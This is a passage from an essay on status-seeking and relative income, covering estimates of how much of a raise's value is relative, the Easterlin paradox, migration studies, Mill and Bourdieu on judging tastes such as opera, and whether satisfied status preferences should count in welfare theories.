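These studies allow rough estimates of *γ*, the share of a raise's value that disappears if everyone gets the same raise. Wendner and Goulder reviewed earlier research in 2008 and put *γ* between 20 and 40 percent.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Relative share |
|---|---|---|
| Luttmer | Happiness and local income, simplest comparison | About 100% |
| Luttmer | The same, with a better measure of own income | Below 100%, but not reliably so |
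| Solnick and Hemenway | Imaginary incomes | Over 33% for about half of people |
| Wendner and Goulder | Review of earlier estimates | 20–40% |
| Bottan and colleagues | Predictions of what others would choose | 16% |

The highest figure is probably too high, because surveys measure people's own incomes badly, which makes their own income seem to matter less than it does. When Luttmer corrected for this, the estimated effect of people's own income was about three times as large as in his main analysis, and larger than the effect of neighbours' earnings. The low figure from Bottan and colleagues may be too low, because people may also have counted the benefits of living in a richer society.

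Estimates also differ because the studies use different comparison groups. Luttmer's respondents compared themselves with others in their area, and Bottan's with the average American. Luttmer found little or no effect on people who had never married. A *γ* between a sixth and a half seems reasonable for people in rich countries, but there may be no single value. If *γ* is 0.3, a raise for everyone is still worth 70 percent as much to each person as the same raise for her alone.

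### Whether growth makes people happier

If *γ* were 1, economic growth would make nobody happier, because everyone's income would rise together. The economist Richard Easterlin reported something close to this in 1974. Within a country, richer people were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness did not seem to rise as the country grew richer. Easterlin explained this pattern, which became known as the Easterlin paradox, by relative income.

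By the 2000s many researchers believed that money adds little to happiness once basic needs are met. *If money doesn't make us happy, why do we act as if it does?* (Ahuvia, 2008) summarised studies in which income explained only about 2 to 5 percent of the differences in happiness between people in rich countries. But income can explain a small share of these differences and still make people happier, because illness, temperament and marriage also affect happiness. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth published a study in which 33,391 employed Americans reported how they felt at random moments, using their phones. Those with higher incomes felt better on average, and the benefit did not level off at high incomes.

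Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. If much of the benefit of income is relative, the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor countries should be smaller than the gap between people in one country whose incomes differ by as much. They found that the two gaps were about the same, which implies that *γ* is close to 0. They also argued that happiness in Japan, a famous example of the paradox, had seemed flat because the survey questions had changed. But rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and less corrupt governments, which may explain some of the gap between countries.

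In later work with Kelsey O'Connor, Easterlin replied that his critics had confused booms and recessions with long-run growth. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, but Easterlin and O'Connor argued that over decades, countries that grow faster do not become happier faster. The United States is still the hardest case for his critics, because Americans are far richer than in the early 1970s but report being no happier.

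Even if Easterlin is right about the trend, rank may not explain it. People may just get used to what they have, which would keep happiness flat even if they never compared themselves with their neighbours. The Dutch lottery winners were no happier after six months. But Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, so people don't seem to get used to everything.

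People may also change what they mean by their answers. Someone who gave her life a 7 in 1955 might give the same life a 5 today, because she now knows life can be better. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to correct for this in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), using old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present and their past lives. With the correction, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, about in line with economic growth. The result depends on people's memories, and someone who believes in progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

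A survey that Eric Galbraith and colleagues published in 2024 is harder to fit with the view that happiness follows income. It covered 2,966 people in 19 small communities around the world, most with money incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, close to the level in many rich countries. People there may compare themselves only with each other, as Easterlin's account would suggest. They also have land, relatives and food that money income doesn't measure.

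### Why people move to richer places

Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the Harvard survey in his essay *Dunbar's Function*. One reader objected in the comments that if people hate being poorer than those around them, it is strange that so many leave poor countries, where they rank fairly high, for rich ones, where they start near the bottom. Another reader replied that migrants hope to rise, and described immigrants to Canada who had been despondent over their lost standing even though they earned more.

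Migration is strong evidence against a *γ* close to 1. Someone who triples her income by moving to a country where people earn ten times as much as at home is better off if *γ* is below log 3 / log 10, or about 0.48. So migrants may still care about rank, and under most of the estimates above they would choose to move. They may also keep comparing themselves with people at home, who now see them as having higher status.

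Some people may not foresee how they will feel. Luttmer quotes Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, who suggest that someone who buys a small house in a rich area expects it to impress her old neighbours and forgets that she will soon compare it with her new neighbours' larger houses.

New Zealand provides a rare test of how migration affects people, because it holds a lottery for Tongans who want to settle there. *Miserable Migrants?* (2015), by Steven Stillman and colleagues, compared the winners with the losers. The winners became much better off and their mental health improved, but they were less happy than the losers. Although the winners thought, looking back, that they had gained respect by moving, comparison with the people who had stayed behind showed that they had lost it. Homesickness could explain why they were less happy, but it doesn't so easily explain the loss of respect.

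Medical students in the United States face a similar choice on a smaller scale. After graduating they train for several years at a hospital, and most hospitals pay about the same. That salary buys more in a cheaper city and ranks higher in a city with fewer high earners. Purchasing power and rank don't always go together, so Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2017), in *Choosing Your Pond*, could measure them separately. They asked 1,100 students about their two favourite programmes in different cities, what living in each city would cost, and what share of local earners they would earn more than.

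A 1 percent increase in what the salary would buy raised the chance that a student would choose a programme by 0.20 percentage points, and a similar increase in rank raised it by 0.19 points. To check that students were responding to rank itself and not to something else about a city, the researchers randomly gave them real statistics from one of two official sources. Depending on the source, a student considering a salary of $55,000 in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, might learn that she would be richer than 71 percent or 63 percent of earners there. The estimates from this test were less precise, but the students still preferred higher rank.

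So these students did, on average, seem to foresee that rank would matter to them, and some would give up real income for it. But while students who were married or in long-term relationships preferred to be richer than their neighbours, single students preferred their neighbours to be richer. Bottan and Perez-Truglia suggest that this is because single people want a richer dating pool. If so, at least some of the students cared about their neighbours' incomes as a means to something else.

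## Telling a status-driven preference from a value held for its own sake

The single medical students who preferred richer neighbours could probably have explained why, but a taste someone has had for years is harder to explain. Suppose Clara, a successful lawyer of fifty, has had a season ticket to the opera for twenty years and says opera is better than television. She believes she goes for the music, but her brother thinks she goes because successful lawyers do.

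Clara might only mean that she enjoys opera more. Her brother can't contradict that, though he can wonder why she does. But people who call something better usually mean more. *On Common Tastes* describes Kant's distinction between private likings and judgements of beauty. Someone who calls a thing beautiful expects everyone to agree, and "judges not merely for himself, but for all men". If Clara means her remark this way, she thinks people who prefer television are missing something, and she needs to show that this is more than a prejudice of her class.

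### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed settling disputes over which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then that one is more desirable. Mill's stricter test counts a pleasure as superior in quality if these judges prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. If the judges disagree, the majority decides.

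The judges must be equally able to enjoy opera and television. This rules out Clara's brother if he has never sat through an opera, and Clara if she hasn't watched television since 1995. Many people who qualify probably want some of each. They might refuse to give up either for any amount of the other, in which case Mill's stricter test could not rank the two.

Mill knew that many people love noble things when they are young and lose interest later. He thought that they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures because their work and company gave them no chance to use it, and so had not chosen the lower pleasures over the higher. This may be true of a busy parent who no longer has the patience for Wagner. But if we disqualify everyone who turns from opera to television because we assume they have lost the capacity to enjoy opera, the remaining judges are bound to favour opera. We would need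 separate evidence of the loss, such as an inability to tell a good performance from a bad one.

Mill set aside preferences that people hold out of moral duty, but not those they hold for the sake of esteem. He wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a contented fool. We might attribute this to pride or a love of liberty, he said, but the best name for it is a "sense of dignity", which makes people unwilling to sink to what they feel is a lower grade of existence. That may be simple self-respect, but someone who disdains television out of snobbery could describe the feeling in much the same words.

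### Bourdieu's objection

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave reasons to distrust judges of this kind. Surveys had shown that people's tastes in music, painting and books depended closely on how much schooling they had, and to a lesser extent on the class they came from. Bourdieu argued that a work of art interests only people who have learned its code, and that anyone else "feels lost in a chaos of sounds and rhythms". Children from cultivated families pick up the code at home and forget learning it, so their love of art seems natural to them.

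People also use taste to place themselves and each other. Bourdieu wrote that "taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." When Clara calls opera better than television, she also tells her listeners what kind of person she is. Bourdieu quotes a baker from Grenoble who disliked a broadcast in which a singer looked three metres tall one minute and had two-metre arms the next. The baker saw no point in distorting things. Bourdieu thought working-class audiences sometimes took such refinements as a sign that someone wanted to keep the uninitiated out, and he viewed the luxury of opera houses similarly.

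If he is right, the people who know opera well enough to be Mill's judges mostly come from educated families or good schools, and they gain standing if opera counts as better.

The best reply starts from Bourdieu's own account of the code. If people have to learn a code before they can enjoy opera, those who enjoy it will mostly be those who had the chance to learn, however good or bad opera is. Likewise, people who can tell an elegant proof from a clumsy one have usually had years of schooling, but few of us conclude that elegance in proofs is only a mark of class. So we can't tell from the link between taste and schooling whether Clara's education taught her to hear something in opera or merely to look down on people who don't. *Bourdieu 1984*, a commentary on the book, makes a similar point about literature, noting that people also mark their standing with food but nobody would say that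 this is what food is mainly for.

This reply shows only that Mill's judges might be right. To find out whether they are, we would need judges with nothing to gain from their verdict. A teenager who loves opera even though he loses friends over it gives better evidence than Clara, and so does a rich man who knows the repertoire well but would rather watch television. We would also have to count the people who learned about opera, disliked it and stopped going. Ideally, researchers would teach a random group of children to follow both opera and the best television drama, and ask them in private many years later which they would rather keep. Without a study like that, the preference of most opera connoisseurs is weak evidence that opera is better.

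### Five tests

Even if opera is better than television, Clara may still go to it for the status. To find out, we can ask, as we did about the egg collector, whether she would want opera if no one ever knew, if everyone had it, or if it went out of fashion. We can also ask whether she would want it if something else brought her equal standing, and whether she would want it if she knew where the desire came from. Some of the experiments with credit cards and T-shirts resemble these tests, but they measured averages, so we can learn little about one person from them.

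Suppose first that Clara could go to the opera only if nobody ever found out. She might stop going because she would miss discussing the performance with a friend, which has more to do with friendship than status. The test hardly makes sense for performers, because a soprano who may never sing to anyone has lost much of the point of singing. We can improve it by keeping other people present but removing the credit, for example by asking whether the soprano would sing behind a mask, under a name nobody could trace to her, or whether Clara would go to the opera in a foreign city where she knew no one.

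One test of whether Clara values opera for its own sake is whether she would still want her season ticket if everyone in her city had one, since she would no longer stand out. We have to imagine enough good seats for everyone, because otherwise she might lose interest only because she couldn't get one. But someone who cares only about status can still pass this test. A man who goes to the opera to avoid looking ignorant at dinner has more reason to go when all the other guests have been.

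Taking away Clara's status might spoil her evening even if she loves the music most. It seems fairer to keep her status the same and change only how she could earn it. Suppose her colleagues came to admire people who grow orchids as much as people who know opera. If she wanted only their admiration, she might switch to whichever took less time and money. Of the five tests, this is probably the best at detecting a present wish for admiration. But Clara has spent twenty years learning about opera, so even if she wanted only status, she might stay with it to avoid starting again. We should therefore ask what she would choose if she were new to both. A harder problem is that Clara may want people to admire her ear for music in particular, and praise for her orchids wouldn't satisfy that.

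If opera went out of fashion, even someone who loved it might lose interest as opera companies closed and good singers chose other careers. Loyalty to an unfashionable art can also bring status of its own. In *Bourdieu's theory of taste*, the blogger dynomight describes sometimes buying cheap beer but never middling brands such as Blue Moon or Peroni, and putting this down to being quirky and free-spirited. Dynomight then noticed the same pattern elsewhere, with highbrow and lowbrow things always acceptable and middlebrow things never so. If Clara loves opera and trashy dating shows but can't bear musicals, we should suspect a status motive, since opera has far more in common with a musical than with a dating show.

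Finally, suppose Clara learns that she first went to the opera to impress a senior partner at her firm. If she then loses interest, she may never have loved the music, or she may be afraid of looking like a snob, in which case she is still acting for the sake of status. If she keeps going, she may say that everyone starts somewhere but still be trying to impress the senior partner.

We can learn more from what Clara does than from how she answers these questions, because someone who goes to the opera to seem like a music lover will give a music lover's answers, perhaps sincerely. If she once lived for two years in a town where nobody cared about opera, it would help to know whether she listened to any there. Using several tests is better than relying on one, since they go wrong for different reasons. The tests may well show that she has both motives. Whether her wish for status should then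 count for less is a question about welfare.

### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

None of these tests removes the imagined approval that Byrnes thinks people find rewarding, which Clara could enjoy even alone behind a locked door.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith distinguished the desire for praise from the better desire to be praiseworthy, meaning to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. He argued that we judge ourselves by imagining how a fair and well-informed spectator would see us. Someone who imagines approval may want to deserve praise rather than receive it. He can do well in secret and enjoy the thought of how people would regard him if they knew, whereas a vain person enjoys the regard he already has, even when he knows it is mistaken.

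We can therefore test Clara with praise she doesn't deserve. Suppose she dozes through the second act of *Parsifal*, and a friend later compliments her on a shrewd remark about it that somebody else made. If she is delighted, she wants praise. If she is uncomfortable and corrects the mistake, she probably wants to be someone who understands *Parsifal*. Smith made a similar point about lawsuits. A man who only wanted to know whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges, because he would then learn nothing from their verdict.

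However, wanting praise isn't always vanity. Smith observed that other people's opinions matter more to us when we are unsure of our own. Poets can't prove that their work is good, so criticism hurts them deeply. Racine decided to stop writing for the stage after *Phèdre* had a cool reception. But Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, two mathematicians Smith knew, never seemed to mind when the public ignored their best work. In *Self-Esteem and Competition*, Gilabert similarly points out that people may value recognition in itself or treat it as evidence that they have met a standard. A young soprano who reads every review may just want to know whether she can sing. If so, we would expect her to care less about reviews as she becomes surer of her voice, and to care more about an expert's opinion than a crowd's.

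Smith's distinction doesn't fully answer Bourdieu. Smith thought that a person who grew up alone could not judge his own character, because we learn to see ourselves through other people's reactions. The spectator Clara imagines may therefore have the tastes of a successful lawyer, so she can sincerely want to deserve praise and still be wrong about what deserves it.

### When doing well means doing better than others

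Clara also sings in an amateur chorus and wants to sing well. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that we have no standard for doing something well apart from how others do it or could do it. If he was right, wanting to be good at something would be hard to separate from wanting to rank above other people.

Andrew Mason argued that self-esteem doesn't have to depend on comparison with others. *The Problem of Self-Esteem* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) describes his example of a boat-builder, who can see whether the boat floats without looking at anyone else's. Comparison may matter more once the builder also wants the boat to be beautiful. But people can also take pride in doing as well as they are able to, even if others do much better. Mason argued that we can't judge whether someone has done this just by comparing people, because we couldn't then tell someone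 who had developed a modest talent from someone born with a greater one.

People can also use comparison as evidence of how well they do something. In *Comparative Pride*, Morgan-Knapp (2019) imagines a young violinist who applies to a summer camp and learns that the jury found her phrasing the most nuanced of hundreds of applicants. She had taken her phrasing for granted, but now she notices it and is proud of it. To check whether she is proud of her phrasing or her rank, we can ask how she would feel if the other applicants had played just as well. Nozick conceded in a footnote that comparison may not suit the most important things. He saw nothing wrong with wanting to be as enlightened as possible, but thought it bizarre to want to be the most enlightened person alive.

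Records and matches are harder cases, because they compare people by definition. In 2015 Claire Tuggle swam the 200-yard freestyle in 1:58.20, a US record for girls aged ten and under. Morgan-Knapp thinks that a swimmer like her can be proud of swimming so fast, but that being faster than others adds nothing to the worth of the swim. This seems too strict for games like chess, where trying to win is part of playing well. Even there, wanting to win differs from wanting rank. A player who would rather lose a close game to a master than beat beginners cares about good chess, while one who seeks out weak opponents probably cares more about being ahead of others.

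Competition can also change what people want. Gilabert describes a worker who beats other applicants to a job and is proud of being able to provide for a family, not of having won. But Gilabert adds that people who compete for reasons like this can come to care about winning itself. So a desire for rank can grow out of other desires, just as a love of opera can grow out of a desire for status.

### When an origin discredits a value

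Even if Clara's brother proves that she took up opera to impress people, he still has to explain why that bears on whether opera is better than television. Philosophers call rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. But some origins do discredit a belief. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief is in fact true, since one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. But the person no longer has a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

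Arguments of this kind are called debunking arguments. Someone making one identifies the cause of a belief, such as natural selection or a wish for status, and argues that this cause would produce the belief whether or not it was true. If both points are correct, the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true.

Clara's brother has good grounds for his claim about the cause, but status may depend on quality in a way that the pill's effect does not depend on the merits of botany. If people mostly admire the skilled, as Henrich and Gil-White argued, copying the tastes of admired people is one way to learn from those who know more. But the field evidence is mixed, and the senior partner's skill at law doesn't show that he has good taste in music.

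Clara has also had twenty years to find better reasons. Someone who learns about the pill can look up baobabs in a botany book, but Clara has only her own enjoyment to go on. The wish to impress people may have shaped that too, just as a high price can make wine taste better. She should ask whether her enjoyment depends on the quality of what she hears. If a superb performance by an unknown company thrills her and a dull one by a famous company bores her, she is responding to something other than prestige. If she can't tell them apart without reading the programme, her brother has a strong case.

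A debunking argument works only against attitudes that can be mistaken. Dale and Saad point out that nobody can debunk etiquette by tracing its evolution, because we think people's attitudes determine what good etiquette is. Clara's liking for opera seems safe for a similar reason, since she isn't claiming anything that could be false. Her brother's argument could undermine her further claim that everyone else should agree. On some views, however, moral facts depend on what people would accept if they reflected with full information, and Dale and Saad note that a value's origin could then matter because of how people would react to it. If what is worthwhile for Clara depends on her reflection in the same way, the origin of her taste would matter in the case where fully understanding it would make her lose the taste.

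Many valuable things were made partly for display. Bourdieu, drawing on the historian Michael Baxandall, describes how the patrons of Filippo Lippi and Piero della Francesca wanted value for money and prized expensive colours such as gold and ultramarine. Today, people who don't know what ultramarine cost love these paintings for other reasons.

Mill described a similar change within a single life. People first want money for what it can buy, but some come to want it more than anything it could buy. Fame, power and virtue can also become ends in themselves. If such an origin discredited a value, it would discredit the love of virtue along with the love of money. Mill judged these desires by their effects, and thought people should cultivate the love of virtue as far as possible because it benefits everyone, but tolerate the others only until they do more harm than good. He also warned that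 people can go on wanting something out of habit, which is no sign that it is good. Clara may have renewed her ticket last year only out of habit.

Dale and Saad also worry that debunking arguments can go too far. An AI system might correctly learn to reject a bias against other species because it comes from tribal feeling, and then discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family for the same reason. We would make a similar mistake if we rejected every value that people first learned by seeking approval, because we would then reject honesty, which children learn partly through praise.

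### Whether most people want status for its own sake

Clara's brother might say that she wants status, like everyone else. In online discussions, some people have argued that most of us, perhaps nine in ten, want status for its own sake, while a few want it only for what it helps them get. Others reply that "status" lumps together several things people want, such as respect, affection and being useful. For example, a hunter who gives spare meat to a neighbour with hungry children gains a grateful ally and a good reputation, but he may be thinking only about the children.

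The critics are right that these desires are different. But the people who paid for applause in Huberman and colleagues' experiment seem to have wanted admiration for its own sake, though they may not have wanted to rank above others.

It is hard to learn by asking people whether they value something for its own sake or for the status it brings. Someone who tells a forum of truth-seekers that they care about truth and not status may win status by saying so. Willingness to make sacrifices for status also doesn't prove that people value status for its own sake, because people make sacrifices for money too, and most of them want money for what it buys.

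In *The Futility of Status and Signalling*, the pseudonymous forum writer Ape in the coat uses countersignalling to show how status can explain any behaviour after the fact. One can call buying luxuries signalling and not buying them countersignalling. By the same reasoning, one could say that Clara goes to the opera to show refinement, but if she stayed home and watched television, one could say she was showing that she didn't need to prove her refinement.

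A reader called Razied replied that we can make clear predictions about someone who seeks status. Such a person will be annoyed when a manager mentions their idea in a meeting without crediting them, and will sometimes bring up their own achievements. Ape in the coat agreed that this works for what he called the "boring" idea, that status is one motive among others and stronger in some people. He objected to the "exciting" idea that all behaviour is status-seeking, which people confuse with the boring one. Hanson's estimate that signalling accounts for well over 90 percent of behaviour comes close to the exciting idea.

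We can also test for countersignalling if we say in advance who will do it. If lawyers use opera the way the job applicants used their grades, mid-ranking lawyers at Clara's firm should talk about opera more than the most eminent partners do.

Ape in the coat also complains that accusations of signalling derail arguments. One person proposes a policy, another accuses them of signalling virtue, and they end up arguing about motives instead of the policy. Smith made a similar complaint in the eighteenth century about "splenetic philosophers" who blamed vanity for actions that came from a desire to deserve praise. He thought observers choose the harsher or the kinder explanation partly based on whether they like the person. Even if Clara's brother is right about why she goes to the opera, he could be wrong about whether it is better than television.

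## Whether satisfied status preferences count as welfare

Maria Callas demanded that every opera house where she sang pay her a dollar more than its next highest-paid singer. In 1965, the basketball player Bill Russell insisted on a salary of $100,001 because his rival Wilt Chamberlain was getting $100,000. In *Priority and position*, Freiman (2013) tells both stories to show how much people care about their standing. An extra dollar buys almost nothing, so if it made Callas or Russell better off, it was because it put them ahead. Whether being ahead is good for someone, all else equal, depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main theories of that.

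### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter. In their view, Callas gained from the dollar if she enjoyed being ahead, and she would have gained just as much if the opera house had lied to her about what the others earned. A manager could have pleased every singer in the company by telling each one in private that she was the best paid, though most of us would think he had cheated them. Hedonists also have to count the pleasure of gloating over a rival just as they count the pleasure of singing.

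Desire theorists think that a person is better off when she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out. On this view, the manager's lie would do nothing for Callas. But suppose she wanted to be the best-paid soprano in the world and, while she slept, the only better-paid soprano lost her voice in Buenos Aires. Callas would then be better off, though nothing in her own life had changed. Some desire theorists avoid this kind of result by counting only desires about a person's own life. But a desire for rank is about both her own life and other people's, so this restriction doesn't settle whether it counts.

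People also want things because they misjudge them. The economist John Harsanyi therefore counted only what he called true preferences, those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a clear head. Someone who understood how little he would enjoy a promotion might stop caring about outranking his colleagues. But it is hard to know what even one person would want under those conditions, and an optimiser would have to know it for everyone.

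According to the third theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. G. E. Moore's list included friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and other philosophers have added knowledge and achievement. Such lists rarely include rank. Callas's singing would have been the same achievement even if a soprano in the next town had been better paid. A list might include the respect of other people, but Callas could be respected without being respected more than they were. It is hard to justify a list to someone who disagrees with it, and Bourdieu might have pointed out that the people who write these lists tend to be knowledgeable and accomplished themselves.

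So Callas may well have been better off, at least by the first two theories, but the singer she outranked may have been worse off. On most arguments for ignoring a wish like hers, she does gain, but her gain gives no one else a reason to help her.

### The case for leaving some preferences out

Economists usually judge a society by how well it satisfies people's preferences, whatever those are. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a minority was present bothered them. If the majority were large enough, adding up everyone's satisfaction could favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that in real life nobody's hatred is intense enough to outweigh what the victims would suffer. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the hatred need not be intense if enough people share it. Chang concludes that the hatred should have no weight,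 because a large enough majority could make up for even a small one.

Harsanyi was a utilitarian who wanted society to maximize the total satisfaction of people's preferences, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we have a duty to satisfy other people's preferences only because we owe them general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He still counted spiteful people and all their other preferences.

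Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. He would count only the personal ones. A white applicant might support a law school's refusal to admit Black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. If external preferences counted too, Dworkin argued, a person's chances would depend partly on how much others liked or respected him, and society would no longer be treating people as equals. For the same reason he excluded some kindly wishes, such as a wish that people of one's own race do well.

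Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion laundering preferences. He compared it with giving people rights, which stop a government from acting on the majority's contempt for a minority but still let it weigh that contempt when deciding what to do. He thought that even weighing it showed the minority disrespect. Goodin also looked to a person's other preferences for reasons to exclude one. For example, a man who envies his sister may wish that he didn't. In another example, which Goodin borrowed from Jon Elster, a country gains diplomatic recognition from its own colony, but the recognition is worthless because the colony isn't free to refuse it. Similarly, a man who humiliates people to win their admiration destroys what would make it worth having.

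### Whether a wish for rank is antisocial

A wish to be ahead of others is not obviously on Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences. Everyone who enters a piano competition wants the other pianists to lose, but most entrants bear them no ill will and would be glad if their rivals won elsewhere.

We can distinguish wanting to be ahead from wanting a rival to suffer by offering different ways to get ahead. Suppose Callas and another soprano earn the same, and the opera house can either pay Callas a dollar more or pay the other soprano a dollar less. If Callas prefers the raise or is indifferent, she may only want to be ahead. If she prefers her rival's pay cut, even though the raise would leave her a dollar richer, she probably wants her rival to suffer, and Harsanyi would ignore that preference.

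The people who offered more for Imas and Madarász's art print when a stranger might miss out could hardly have had a grudge against the stranger. But if Imas and Madarász are right about the motive, these buyers enjoyed the print more because of the stranger's disappointment, which seems mildly antisocial in Harsanyi's sense.

Dworkin's distinction is harder to apply to Callas, because she wanted something for herself and less of it for others. Chang points out that Dworkin never said what counts as a good. If being the best paid is a good, then Callas had an ordinary personal preference for it. But a bigot could also call living in an all-white town a good, and then no preference would be external. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps only a person's own sensory or physical experiences. That would exclude the wish for rank, but also many preferences that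 nobody finds objectionable.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the money alone but does so because she loves to please an audience. If we ignore her pleasure in pleasing others, she shouldn't perform. Chang agrees that Dworkin's rule goes too far. In Chang's version, people may act on any of these preferences in their own lives, but may not use their views about others as a reason to impose on them. By this standard, Callas could turn down any opera house that refused her the extra dollar, but no government would have to hold down other singers' pay to please her.

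A wish for rank is different from malice, and we have little reason to ignore it just because not everyone can have it satisfied. If two women want to marry the same man, we don't conclude that neither wish matters. If we counted every wish for rank, they would roughly cancel out, but not exactly, because some people care more than others. And if we weighted these wishes by strength, first place should go to whoever wants it most, and anyone could improve their claim by becoming more competitive. That seems a good reason not to give these wishes full weight.

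### The case for counting low standing

Critics of laundering say that it brings in a moral view while claiming only to count preferences. H. L. A. Hart objected that if we ignore some of a person's preferences, we count that person for less than others. Dworkin had called including these preferences "double counting", but Chang points out that they look like a second vote only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. Kaplow and Shavell would count every taste, including a taste for fairness.

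Harsanyi did rely on a moral view, as his critics say, but he stated it openly. The position that society should consider only how strongly people want something, and never why, is also a moral view. Chang accepts that a theory that excludes some preferences is no longer utilitarian in the usual sense, because it depends on the source of people's satisfaction as well as the amount.

A more serious worry is that by excluding all envy, as Harsanyi would have, we may ignore people who have good reason to mind their position. John Rawls thought that self-respect was perhaps the most important thing a just society could secure for people. He meant a person's conviction that his plan of life is worth carrying out, and his confidence that he can carry it out. Nobody can give this to another person, so Rawls was concerned with its social bases, the institutions and public attitudes that support it.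 Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, quotes his view that a lower position can be bad enough to wound someone's self-respect, and that it would then be unreasonable to ask him to overcome his envy.

Low standing can also do harm that has little to do with envy. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in most of Europe in his day a respectable labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because people would take him for disgracefully poor. Cass thinks smartphones and credit cards now have the same role. Cass also describes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an office turned away a woman whose granddaughter had lost her welfare payments. A neighbour then went on her behalf in designer clothes and apparently got the payments restored. Someone can buy such clothes to get officials to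 listen without wanting to look down on anyone. If officials turn someone away because she looks poor, they harm her even if she feels no shame.

The University of California pay study suggests that the pain of low standing may be greater than the pleasure of high standing, because learning what colleagues earned changed job satisfaction only among the lower paid. If this is true more generally, we can count most of the effect of status on welfare without counting the pleasure of looking down on people. We can't always separate the desire to avoid low standing from the desire for high standing, since a man in the middle may buy a showy car both to keep up with his neighbours and to get ahead of them.

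### Levelling down

Levelling down means taking a good from the better off without giving it to anyone else. Critics of equality often object that this seems perverse, because it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In 2006 Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued that levelling down positional goods does make somebody better off.

Freiman illustrates Brighouse and Swift's argument with two job applicants, Mary, who has a master's degree, and Donna, who has a doctorate. If Donna had not been allowed to take a doctorate, Mary would be no better educated, but she would have a better chance of getting the job, whether or not she envies Donna. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, therefore have some reason to level down education even if they don't care about equality as such. Brighouse and Swift made similar points about health, because a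 healthier applicant can work longer hours, and about wealth, because people who are much poorer than others may lose self-respect or be unable to take part in social life. They accepted that other considerations could outweigh these reasons.

Freiman denies that education is positional in this way. If it were, he argues, more education overall could not help Mary unless she moved up in the ranking. But suppose Donna gets the job, cures cancer, and uses her new funding to hire Mary for a better post than the one Mary lost. Mary's degree has then done more for her than if Donna had never studied, even though Mary still ranks below Donna. The limited number of jobs at any given moment does not make education positional, since the number of apples is also limited and nobody thinks apples are positional.

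He adds that levelling down could be expensive. One estimate is that each year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's growth. If levelling down cut schooling by an average of one year per person, and growth fell from 3 percent to 2.42 percent, a worker who started on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. But that is a much larger cut than removing a few doctorates. The estimate also assumes that schooling makes people more productive, whereas in Spence's model it only shows who was already productive. Freiman answers that credentials still help employers put people in suitable jobs. He also argues that if everyone had the same degree, applicants would compete in some other way, perhaps through music or sport, which might do less for the economy.

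Freiman makes a similar argument about wealth and self-respect. People judge themselves by many standards, and most care about the ones by which they do well. A philosopher wants to publish in good journals, and someone else wants to win the pub quiz. A richer society can support more clubs, hobbies and professions, which gives even its poorer members more ways to be good at something. People also tend to compare themselves with those close to them. A student rejected by medical school will mind that her room-mate got in, but won't think much about the hundreds of strangers who did. Freiman mentions health alongside education and wealth, but leaves open whether health is positional as a means to getting a job.

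The argument about wealth is the weaker of the two. Bourdieu's work on taste shows that people value some of these standards more than others, and the winner of the pub quiz may still know that most of his neighbours respect a surgeon more. When Norway's tax records went online, the gap in happiness between rich and poor widened, even though Norwegians had as many clubs and hobbies as before.

Cass accepts that growth may sometimes help people with less education. Some policies may also make rank matter less, such as forbidding employers to consider qualifications that a job doesn't require. But neither remedy works for a good that consists in having a certain rank, such as first place in a race. Cass argues that status as a citizen is a good of this kind, because nobody can be a second-class citizen unless others are first-class. Prioritarians therefore have a strong reason to want equal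 status for all citizens, even if they accept unequal education and wealth.

### Whether one person's gain must equal another's loss

Brighouse and Swift, among others, described competition for positional goods as zero-sum. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen argues that this is a mistake left over from Hirsch. If one person gets a beachfront house, which is positional in Hirsch's sense, somebody else must go without. But Brighouse and Swift's definition concerns a good's value to its owner, and the value one person gains need not equal the value another loses.

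Suppose two politicians compete to lead their party. One has wanted the job all her life, and the other stood because his friends asked him to. If she wins, she gains more than he loses. Drissen proposes calling such contests "win-lose", meaning that one side can gain only if the other loses, but the gain and the loss can differ in size.

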